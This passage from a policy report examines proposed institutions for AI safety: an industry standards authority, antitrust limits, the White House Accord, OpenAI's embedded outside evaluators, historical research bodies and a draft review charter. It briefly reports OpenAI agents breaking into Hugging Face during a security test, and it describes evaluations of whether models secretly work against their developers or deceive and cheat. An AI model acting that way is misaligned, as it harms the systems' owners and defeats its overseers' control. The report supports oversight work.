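In one of these reports, on assessments by outsiders, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer tested its own model and whether its conclusions follow, and robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. The difference matters because a confirmatory assessor could find that a company had followed its procedure perfectly even if the procedure could not detect the danger. The Forum lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they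 should look.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities in their models. If one company finds a way past its safeguards, the others can check whether it works on their own models. The agreement covers these warnings rather than model weights, training data or training methods, so the members hold back what gives them a commercial advantage, as SEMATECH's members did. Each company decides what is worth reporting, and its rivals cannot easily tell whether it has left something out.

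The Forum's main contribution to research is the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's founders and several philanthropists announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million for independent researchers, less than a third of what the British-run Alignment Project has raised. The fund has invited proposals on biological risks, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents. Like the Alignment Project, it makes grants to separate teams and has no research staff of its own. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund at first, but the Forum took over in 2025. An association of AI companies therefore now runs a fund that is supposed to support independent work on its members' products.

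### From a July proposal to a working group

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would examine the most capable AI models before companies released them. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports his view that the body's funding would have to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

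The companies first wanted the government to take part. The White House considered a public–private body and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of the original reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

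Meanwhile, the companies had come under pressure to act. In July, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on Hassabis's idea.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI's statement confirms the talks, but reports of the authority's name, timetable and functions rely on unnamed people familiar with the plan. In late September the working group was still discussing who should lead the authority and what it should do, and the authority's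 founding remains unconfirmed.

### Standards, auditors and perhaps tests

By 李's account, the authority would

- support outside testing of models before their release;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- set out in practical terms what the companies' earlier voluntary commitments require;
- decide what qualifications independent auditors need.

All of this is standard-setting rather than research, but standards, like inspections, depend on researchers first developing reliable tests. Setting a standard too early could do harm, because companies might train their models to pass a weak test and then treat passing as proof of safety.

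The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. To do so, the authority would need engineers, computing power and access to unreleased models, and it would begin to resemble the laboratories that researchers have proposed. The American government's institute already runs some of these tests. Some members of the group doubted that the institute had the resources to run enough of them and wanted to add more tests, but they had not settled how to divide the work.

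The group had considered several people for chief executive or chair, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but had not contacted everyone on the list.

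The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a group that evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's institute and is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Both know the subject very well, but their ties to OpenAI mean the authority would need rules on when such advisers must stand aside.

The comparison with FINRA also offers limited reassurance, because the AI authority would have neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Stan noted that nobody had set out the AI authority's powers of enforcement. If a company could leave whenever it expected to fail a test, the authority would have little power over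 the companies it most needed to restrain.

### Objections from smaller companies and open developers

The authority would set the threshold for which models count as frontier models, so three leading companies could have a large say in when their competitors must submit to testing. Meta and many developers who publish their models' weights would probably not be assessed in the first round, but the authority could include them once their models became capable enough.

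Testing can burden a small company far more than a large one. If the required assessments cost $5 million for each new model, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of it on one model, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. Some requirements could also be impossible for open developers to meet. Once they have published a model's weights, they cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it, unlike a company that runs its model on its own computers.

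Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Cohere and Meta both compete with the companies planning the authority, so they would have reason to object even if the rules were fair.

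Other critics doubt that the companies would regulate themselves strictly enough. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

The companies can reply that they asked for federal oversight first and that the White House told them to begin without it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has also called on the government to establish formal standards and a regulator. A capability threshold would exempt small developers whose models are not dangerous, which is a good answer to the complaint about cost. It doesn't answer the complaint about control, because the companies would still be writing rules for their rivals. Giving some votes to independent scientists and open developers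 would do more to address that complaint.

### What competitors may agree on

Under antitrust law, American courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They usually weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm to competition, and the 1984 law that protected SEMATECH requires them to do so. In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that set standards through open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in those organisations.

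For AI companies, the risks are roughly as follows.

| Agreement | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Publishing a common method for testing models | Low, because anyone can use it and the companies still compete |
| Warning one another about flaws and attacks | Low, if they do not also discuss prices or product plans |
| Requiring every member to pass a common test before release | Moderate, and higher if the test shuts out rivals |
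| Jointly delaying models or limiting training | High, because it resembles a restriction on output |

A lawsuit is already testing the last of these. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

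The plaintiffs say the companies made most of this agreement in public on 12 September, when Musk, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed Amodei's essay. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This evidence of a deal looks thin. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through. A written agreement through a standards authority would be much easier to prove.

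The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves whether to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Amodei had foreseen the problem in his essay, which said the government need not join the companies' discussions but should issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Such a waiver might reassure companies that want to compare test results or incidents, but it would not necessarily cover an agreement to slow down, which goes well beyond a conversation. Even if federal officials promised not to prosecute, customers could normally still sue, so the companies would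 probably need an act of Congress to protect them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the Trump administration and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about how the companies control their own models. According to Reuters, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they later accepted deadlines at a meeting with officials.

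By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce by then how it will introduce internal controls, including some to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies aim to have independent board committees meet by that date to review whether they are complying.

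The Accord makes outside checks possible with little antitrust risk, because a company can hire an auditor without discussing its plans with rivals. It also includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the public–private body. But none of the commitments Reuters lists is an antitrust exemption, so companies that agree to slow down together have no more legal protection than before.

Separate auditors may also examine different things and reach conclusions that nobody can compare. The standards authority could solve this by setting common methods and deciding who is qualified to use them. But on the reported timetable, the companies may have to choose their auditors before the authority exists.

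### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work supports its commitments under the Accord. The agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge that month to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees.

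The case for letting evaluators work inside a company is that testing a finished model comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. The model's safety depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot examine by sending the model questions.

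Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the four projects, and Apollo and Transluce have published their own accounts.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models (some unreleased), training data and monitoring records |
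| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, which it analyses with its own software |

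METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and has provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually open account of the pilot's terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI will see the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other confidential information. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. The OpenAI Foundation's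 safety and security committee, which can halt a release, will receive the full report.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. These terms restrict publication more than those of the Six Cities reanalysis, which let the Health Effects Institute publish its methods and results in full.

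OpenAI had also set out principles for outside assessors in September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible when a report describes a flaw that criminals could use, but a long delay could keep customers from learning that they are using an unsafe model.

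Critics mostly object to OpenAI's control over the evaluators' access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI often approves the evaluators' staff and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce also said in its own announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

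In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Screening evaluators for security risks is reasonable, since they will handle secrets worth billions of dollars, but letting the company choose which employees they can interview is harder to defend, because it may leave out someone who knows about a hidden problem.

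Time is another constraint. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had only six days on site when they investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators who stay for six weeks or four months should be able to check more of the evidence themselves.

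OpenAI told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not agreed on the details. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers should be able to check whether the next agreement allows more access.

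## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The institutions below range from a learned society of the 1660s to a proposed European laboratory that was never founded. Years are counted from the first serious proposal to the founding document. The last three columns show whether the institution survived, how good its research was and whether its founders got what they wanted.

| Institution | Legal form | Who pays | Who decides | What members share | Years to found | Survived | Good research | Founders' aims |
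|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society | Learned society | Its Fellows | A council that the Fellows elect | Meetings, letters, some experiments | 2 | Yes | Yes | Partly met |
| CERN | Treaty organisation | States, by national income | A council with one vote per state | Accelerators and results | 4 | Yes | Yes | Met |
| IIASA | Non-governmental institute | Academies, mostly with state money | A council, by consensus | Studies and models | 6 | Yes | Some of it | Partly met |
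| ITER | Treaty organisation | Seven members, mostly in kind | A council, by consensus | A reactor and its technology | 21 | So far | Too early | Not yet met |
| SEMATECH | Research consortium | Chip makers, and the Pentagon until 1996 | Member companies | Research on equipment | 1 | Yes, with a new aim | Useful, but by how much is uncertain | Partly met |
| Health Effects Institute (HEI) | Jointly funded non-profit | The EPA and vehicle makers, half each | An independent board | Findings on pollution | 2 | Yes | Yes | Mostly met |
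| British and American AI institutes | Government institutes | One government each | Ministers and officials | Test methods, some findings | Under 1 | So far | Yes | Met better in Britain |
| Network of AI institutes | Statement of intent | Each member pays its own staff | Members, by agreement | Test methods | Under 1 | So far | Modest | Partly met |
| FHI | Part of a university | Mostly philanthropists | Its director, but the faculty controlled hiring | Publications | Not known | Closed in 2024 | Yes | Met until it closed |
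| OpenAI | Non-profit that controls a company | Donors, then investors | The non-profit's board | Some research | Under 1 | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| LawZero | Non-profit | Governments and donors | Its own board | Not yet clear | Not known | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Frontier Model Forum | Non-profit association | AI companies | AI companies | Warnings about flaws | Under 1 | So far | Mostly funds others | Hard to judge |
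| European "CERN for AI" | Planned joint undertaking | States and some companies, in the plan | Political representatives, in the plan | Computers and models, in the plan | Never founded | No | None | Not met |

ITER and IIASA, the two institutions that brought rival powers together, took the longest to found. The bodies founded in less than a year needed no treaty.

### Seven candidate conditions

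A condition is not necessary for success if even one institution succeeded without it, and it does not guarantee success if an institution met it and still failed.

The most familiar condition is a resource that no member can afford alone. This fits CERN, but either the EPA or the car makers could have paid for HEI's studies, and each superpower spent only about $2 million a year on IIASA. These funders could not get credibility or contact with the other side on their own. The condition still holds if it is broadened to include anything that members cannot get separately, but then it excludes very little.

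The United States tried to pay alone for a giant particle accelerator, the superconducting super collider. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) puts its price at $5 billion and notes that the House of Representatives voted in 1992 to halt the funding. CERN was then planning a similar machine at about an eighth of the cost. Physicists from other fields had also told Congress that the collider would take money from their research, and *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* credits their testimony with ending the project. A rich country may drop a project it can afford, and no treaty obliged the United States to continue this one.

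SEMATECH contradicts the idea that results must have little commercial or military value for members to share them. Its members joined to make money, and the Pentagon paid because American weapons depended on chips. But the companies kept their manufacturing methods secret and shared research on machines that they all bought. Members can apparently share valuable results if they don't have to reveal what gives them an advantage over each other.

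Most of the bodies that brought together states or opponents started with help from a sponsor who could convene the parties. UNESCO did this for CERN, and the head of the EPA did it for HEI. OpenAI's founders didn't need such a sponsor because they needed only one another and some donors. Even a powerful sponsor does not guarantee success. The United States put the Baruch Plan before the United Nations but could not make the Soviet Union accept it, and the president of the European Commission did not get her research council beyond a virtual pilot.

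The evidence on long financial commitments is mixed. CERN's members could not leave for seven years, and Frazier adds that several of them closed national physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. But the Royal Society survived with most of its subscriptions unpaid, while FHI closed after winning a grant it was not allowed to spend freely. Secure money matters most when a half-finished project is worthless, as with an accelerator. It matters less for an institute that publishes studies, because the institute can shrink in a bad year and recover.

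SEMATECH also contradicts the rule that funders should not choose the research, because its members did choose it. The rule holds when outsiders must trust the findings, as with HEI's. CERN's member states control the budget, but Frazier describes advisory committees whose members elect one another on merit, regardless of nationality.

ITER began with an enormous task and still exists, so an institution can survive without a modest first task. But ITER's delays count against starting that way, and SEMATECH, which began with a whole factory, had to change its programme in its second year. Starting small does not always lead to something larger, since the network of AI institutes has held several joint exercises but still has no staff of its own.

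Rules for exit are the only condition on the list with large-scale evidence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 international organisations from 1909. They used survival analysis to estimate how withdrawals changed the risk that an organisation still in existence would soon end. Withdrawals in general did not raise this risk, even when several states left, but the departure of a founding member did, perhaps because the organisation lost leadership and legitimacy.

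They also found, to their surprise, that organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. The shock sometimes led to reforms, and some powerful states came back, as the United States did at IIASA. These findings are correlations, and a founder may leave because it already sees that the organisation is failing. Still, they suggest that a charter should prepare for the loss of a founder. The Royal Society survived without an effective way to stop members drifting away, so such rules are not strictly necessary.

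### Survivors and small numbers

Most of the institutions in these cases have survived, as have most of the international research bodies that people propose as models. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research showing that more than a third of international organisations no longer exist. A body that closed after five years leaves much less to study than a successful one, which keeps archives and attracts historians.

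Studying only the institutions that survived can mislead. Suppose founders set up 100 institutions, 80 of them with a royal charter, and half of each group fail. The charter makes no difference to survival, since 80% of the survivors and 80% of the failures had one. But a historian who studies only the 50 survivors finds that 40 had a charter and may conclude that charters keep institutions alive.

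The small number of cases creates a separate problem. Suppose that 70% of all institutions have a certain feature, and that it does not affect success. The chance that six successful institutions all have it is

0.7⁶ = about 12%.

If someone tests seven such features, independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them appears in all six successes is

1 − (1 − 0.12)⁷ = about 59%.

A feature shared by every success could therefore easily be a coincidence. The contradictions above are more reliable, because one clear counterexample disproves a rule however few cases there are. But they still depend on judgement about which cases succeeded. Someone who counts SEMATECH as a failure because it abandoned its original aim would not accept it as a counterexample.

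The evidence therefore supports only modest advice. Members should gain something they cannot get alone and be able to share the results without giving up their competitive advantages. The first task should be small enough to begin before every party has fully committed, and the body should be able to survive the loss of a founder. If outsiders must believe its findings, its funders should not choose or judge the research.

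### When a safety method improves the product

The second piece of advice is the hardest for AI safety researchers to follow, because much of their work is dual-use. Researchers testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack have to look for ways to bring out its full ability, since an attacker would try hard to do the same.

One such method was to tell models to "think step by step". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that this instruction significantly improved results on many tasks and that some companies now build it into their models' standing instructions. A laboratory that developed the method to measure how dangerous models are would also have shown every developer how to improve its products.

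Reinforcement learning from human feedback is another example. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The method can reduce harmful answers, but it also makes a chatbot much more useful to customers.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such research might worry a government. It might raise the abilities of the best models everywhere, or it might help a rival catch up. A leading country loses more of its lead by sharing a method it already has than by discovering a new one jointly. Suppose its best model scores 80 on a test and its rival's scores 60. A new method that adds 10 points to both leaves the gap at 20. But if the leader already used the method secretly, sharing it would raise only the rival's score and halve the gap.

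### Topics that rival states could study together

Bucknall and colleagues also considered the risks that cooperation might expose other national secrets and that a partner might use the cooperation to do harm. They then compared four areas of technical work.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors might learn about a rival's hardware or security |
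| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident and how to report it | Governments may push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner could use it to build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests may reveal secrets or ways to improve a model |

They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification mostly confirms a claim someone has already made, so it need not reveal anything new about how to build AI. Protocols mostly record what the parties already know. A dishonest partner could hide a backdoor in a verification tool and use it to fake compliance, but developers could publish the code and pay outsiders to find such faults.

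Some work in the harder areas is also fairly safe to share. Testing whether a model invents facts requires no knowledge of weapons, and general software for running tests reveals little about the models. The network's early exercises, which tested openly available models, were of this kind.

The Cold War offers some support for this approach. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both sides gained from preventing an accident.

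Chinese and American researchers already write AI safety papers together. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the United States' most frequent foreign partner on these papers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Their paper assesses the risks of each topic but not its benefits, so the easiest topics to share are not necessarily the most useful.

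Verification has a strong case on both counts, because it could let governments make agreements without trusting each other. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the United States speed up verification research for this reason. They also recommend extending the American lead over China, so people who disagree about cooperation could still support verification research.

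### Treaties take years and models take months

CERN's convention entered into force 57 months after the first public proposal for the laboratory. The leading AI companies now release new models every few months. Fist and colleagues put the time in which AI capabilities double at about seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. If the seven-month rate held for 57 months, capabilities would double about eight times and grow by a factor of

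2^(57/7) = about 280.

This shows how far AI could advance while parliaments were still ratifying a treaty. It is not a forecast, because the trend could slow or speed up, and it measures capability rather than danger.

CERN's provisional agreement and EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing body, are better precedents because neither needed a full treaty first. An AI institution could likewise begin under a provisional agreement or an existing legal form, and postpone a treaty until its members knew whether they needed one. It could also start with research that should remain useful after companies replace the models it was first tried on, such as a mathematical result or a method for telling whether a test gives consistent results.

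### What staff and computing cost

In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute advertised *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* posts to study whether models hide things from their evaluators. It said that most of its offers were between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and that it expected to fill these posts mainly at £85,000 to £95,000. It also pays a pension contribution of about 29% of basic salary.

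Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that researchers at frontier companies earn around $1 million a year, a few stars earn more than $30 million, and postdoctoral researchers at universities earn about $50,000. The typical recruit in the British advertisement would get roughly $120,000, about an eighth of what researchers at frontier companies earn.

The British institute has over 100 technical staff. Paying 100 people $1 million each would cost about £75 million a year, more than the institute's entire annual budget, which Mint reports as £66 million. A shared institution could not match company salaries unless it had a far larger budget or a very small staff.

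A safety institute may not need to match company pay. Epoch AI argues that researchers differ more in pay than in ability. A slightly better researcher can be worth a fortune to a company that serves nearly a billion users and has limited computing power for experiments, because two good researchers cannot always replace one excellent one. An institute that does not depend on a few exceptional researchers could therefore hire people who are nearly as good for much less. It can also offer freedom to publish and, if companies agree, access to models from several of them. But it would still struggle to attract the people who know most about how the newest models work, because companies pay partly for that knowledge.

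Temporary posts would help with recruitment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that government should recruit testing experts for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. SEMATECH's members lent it engineers on similar terms.

Getting enough computing power is an even greater obstacle for a body that wants to build frontier models. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported leaked remarks to investors by Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. OpenAI planned to run its automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total.

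The European plan's figures imply a price of €65,000 for each Nvidia superchip. At that price, a shared institution could buy about 1,500 for €100 million, less than 1% of the number in the plan. Britain's entire AI security package in the 2026 Budget, which techUK's *Budget Bytes* puts at just over £415 million, would buy less than 5% of the number in the plan. Companies can fill part of the gap with in-kind contributions, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing for Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, but these make the recipient somewhat less independent.

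Public bodies can still build useful models that are not at the frontier. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* describes Apertus, a language model built by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. They published its weights, training data and development process, so outside researchers can study how training shaped the model, which they usually cannot do with a company's product. However, researchers could not use Apertus to find a danger that appears only in much more capable systems.

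### Matching the work to the legal form

A single institution would struggle to do everything people want from a "CERN for AI", because different kinds of research need different funders and degrees of secrecy.

| Work | Suitable form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement, meaning common tests and ways to score them | A consortium of government institutes and academies | Members may neglect tests that would embarrass them |
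| Basic theory | A learned society with a journal and a grant fund | Nobody can direct researchers to a neglected problem |
| Research on frontier models | Government institutes, and outside evaluators working inside companies | Companies control access |
| Neutral review of disputed findings | A jointly funded non-profit | Either side can stop paying |

Measurement resembles the equipment research at SEMATECH. Every institute needs reliable tests, and each can apply them separately to models it must keep secret. The members would be good judges of which tests they need, so they could choose most of the research themselves. But they would have a stake in how dangerous a particular model was judged to be, so they should let someone else settle disagreements about that.

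Theorists mainly need salaries, readers and competent reviewers. They can work in many countries without a central building, and most of their results reveal no company secrets. A new learned society could do for them what the Royal Society did in its early decades, when it spent more time judging and spreading research than carrying it out. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* recommends starting with small collaborations between basic scientists, applied researchers and policy specialists. It argues that the field lacks a shared scientific foundation, so one large institution might settle on the wrong questions too early. The argument is sensible for theory but weaker for testing, where several governments already need comparable results.

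Research on frontier models should stay with bodies that can protect the weights, at least until a shared institution has shown that it can keep secrets.

None of these tasks requires a treaty organisation at first. That form suits a large facility that members must fund for decades, or an inspectorate with powers over states. Frazier also doubts that governments would pool their AI resources as CERN's members pooled their physics laboratories, because many want to lead the field. He prefers a panel that regularly assesses existing research, like the one the United Nations now has.

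### A charter for neutral review

Suppose a government institute reports that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company that built the model says the test was flawed. Neither the company nor the government is a good judge of this dispute. A body modelled on HEI could re-examine the evidence, and most of its charter could draw on existing institutions and proposals.

| Clause | What it would say | Precedent |
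|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The body reviews disputed findings on AI safety. It does not build models or recommend laws. | HEI takes no position on regulations |
| Changes of purpose | The board and an outside authority must both agree. | An ERIC needs the European Commission's approval |
| Funding | Governments pay half and AI companies half, and no single payer provides more than a quarter. | HEI's equal halves and CERN's original 25% limit |
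| Company dues | Each company pays a fixed share of its AI revenue up to a ceiling, with no minimum. | SEMATECH's dues, without the minimum that kept small firms out |
| Board | Members are independent of the payers, and a third step down each year. | HEI's board, and the yearly changes to the Royal Society's council |
| Director | The director serves one five-year term, and the board names a successor a year early. | CERN's usual practice, as Frazier describes it |
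| Committees | One committee chooses and oversees reviews, and another judges the finished work. | HEI's Research and Review Committees |
| Requests | Any payer or group of outside researchers can ask for a review. | Harvard's request to HEI, though the right for outsiders would be new |
| Access | The company provides the model and its test records at a secure site, and does the same for each new model. | The Six Cities agreement, though the duty to renew access would be new |
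| Publication | The body publishes its methods and results, except details that would help an attacker. The company can add comments. | The Six Cities reanalysis and the Canadian AI institute's advice on dangerous details |
| Staff | Companies may lend people to build tools but not to judge models. | SEMATECH's loans and HEI's checks for conflicts of interest |
| Leaving | No payer can leave for five years. After that, each must give two years' notice. | CERN's seven-year rule and SEMATECH's notice period |
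| Replacement | If a government leaves, a national academy can take its seat. | The American seat at IIASA |
| Closure | After five years, outsiders judge whether the body's work has changed any decision. If not, the board revises its design or closes it. | Wallsten's proposed institute |

The limit on contributions improves on HEI, which would lose about half its budget if the EPA left. Under the limit, losing one payer would remove at most a quarter of the budget, and a reserve equal to one year's budget could cover that gap for four years. The limit also means the body could not open with fewer than two governments and two companies. The limit would not help if all the companies left together, which they might do after a run of unwelcome findings.

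Companies would need a reason to sign. A favourable review from an independent body would be more convincing than a company's own assurances, especially to customers or governments that had heard the original accusation. A company that expected to lose most of its disputes would not have this incentive. Governments could buy only from companies that joined, but a company under that pressure might hand over as little as the agreement allowed. The charter should therefore let the body publish any refusal of access and the questions it could not answer as a result.

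The pace of the precedents is the hardest feature to carry over to AI. The Six Cities reanalysis took three years, and an AI company would replace a disputed model several times in that period. Krewski's team worked in two stages, first checking the data and reproducing the original results, then testing other explanations. An AI review body could set a deadline of perhaps 90 days for the first stage and take longer over the second. While people were still using the model, reviewers could then establish whether the original test worked as reported, although the first stage would not settle whether the model was dangerous.
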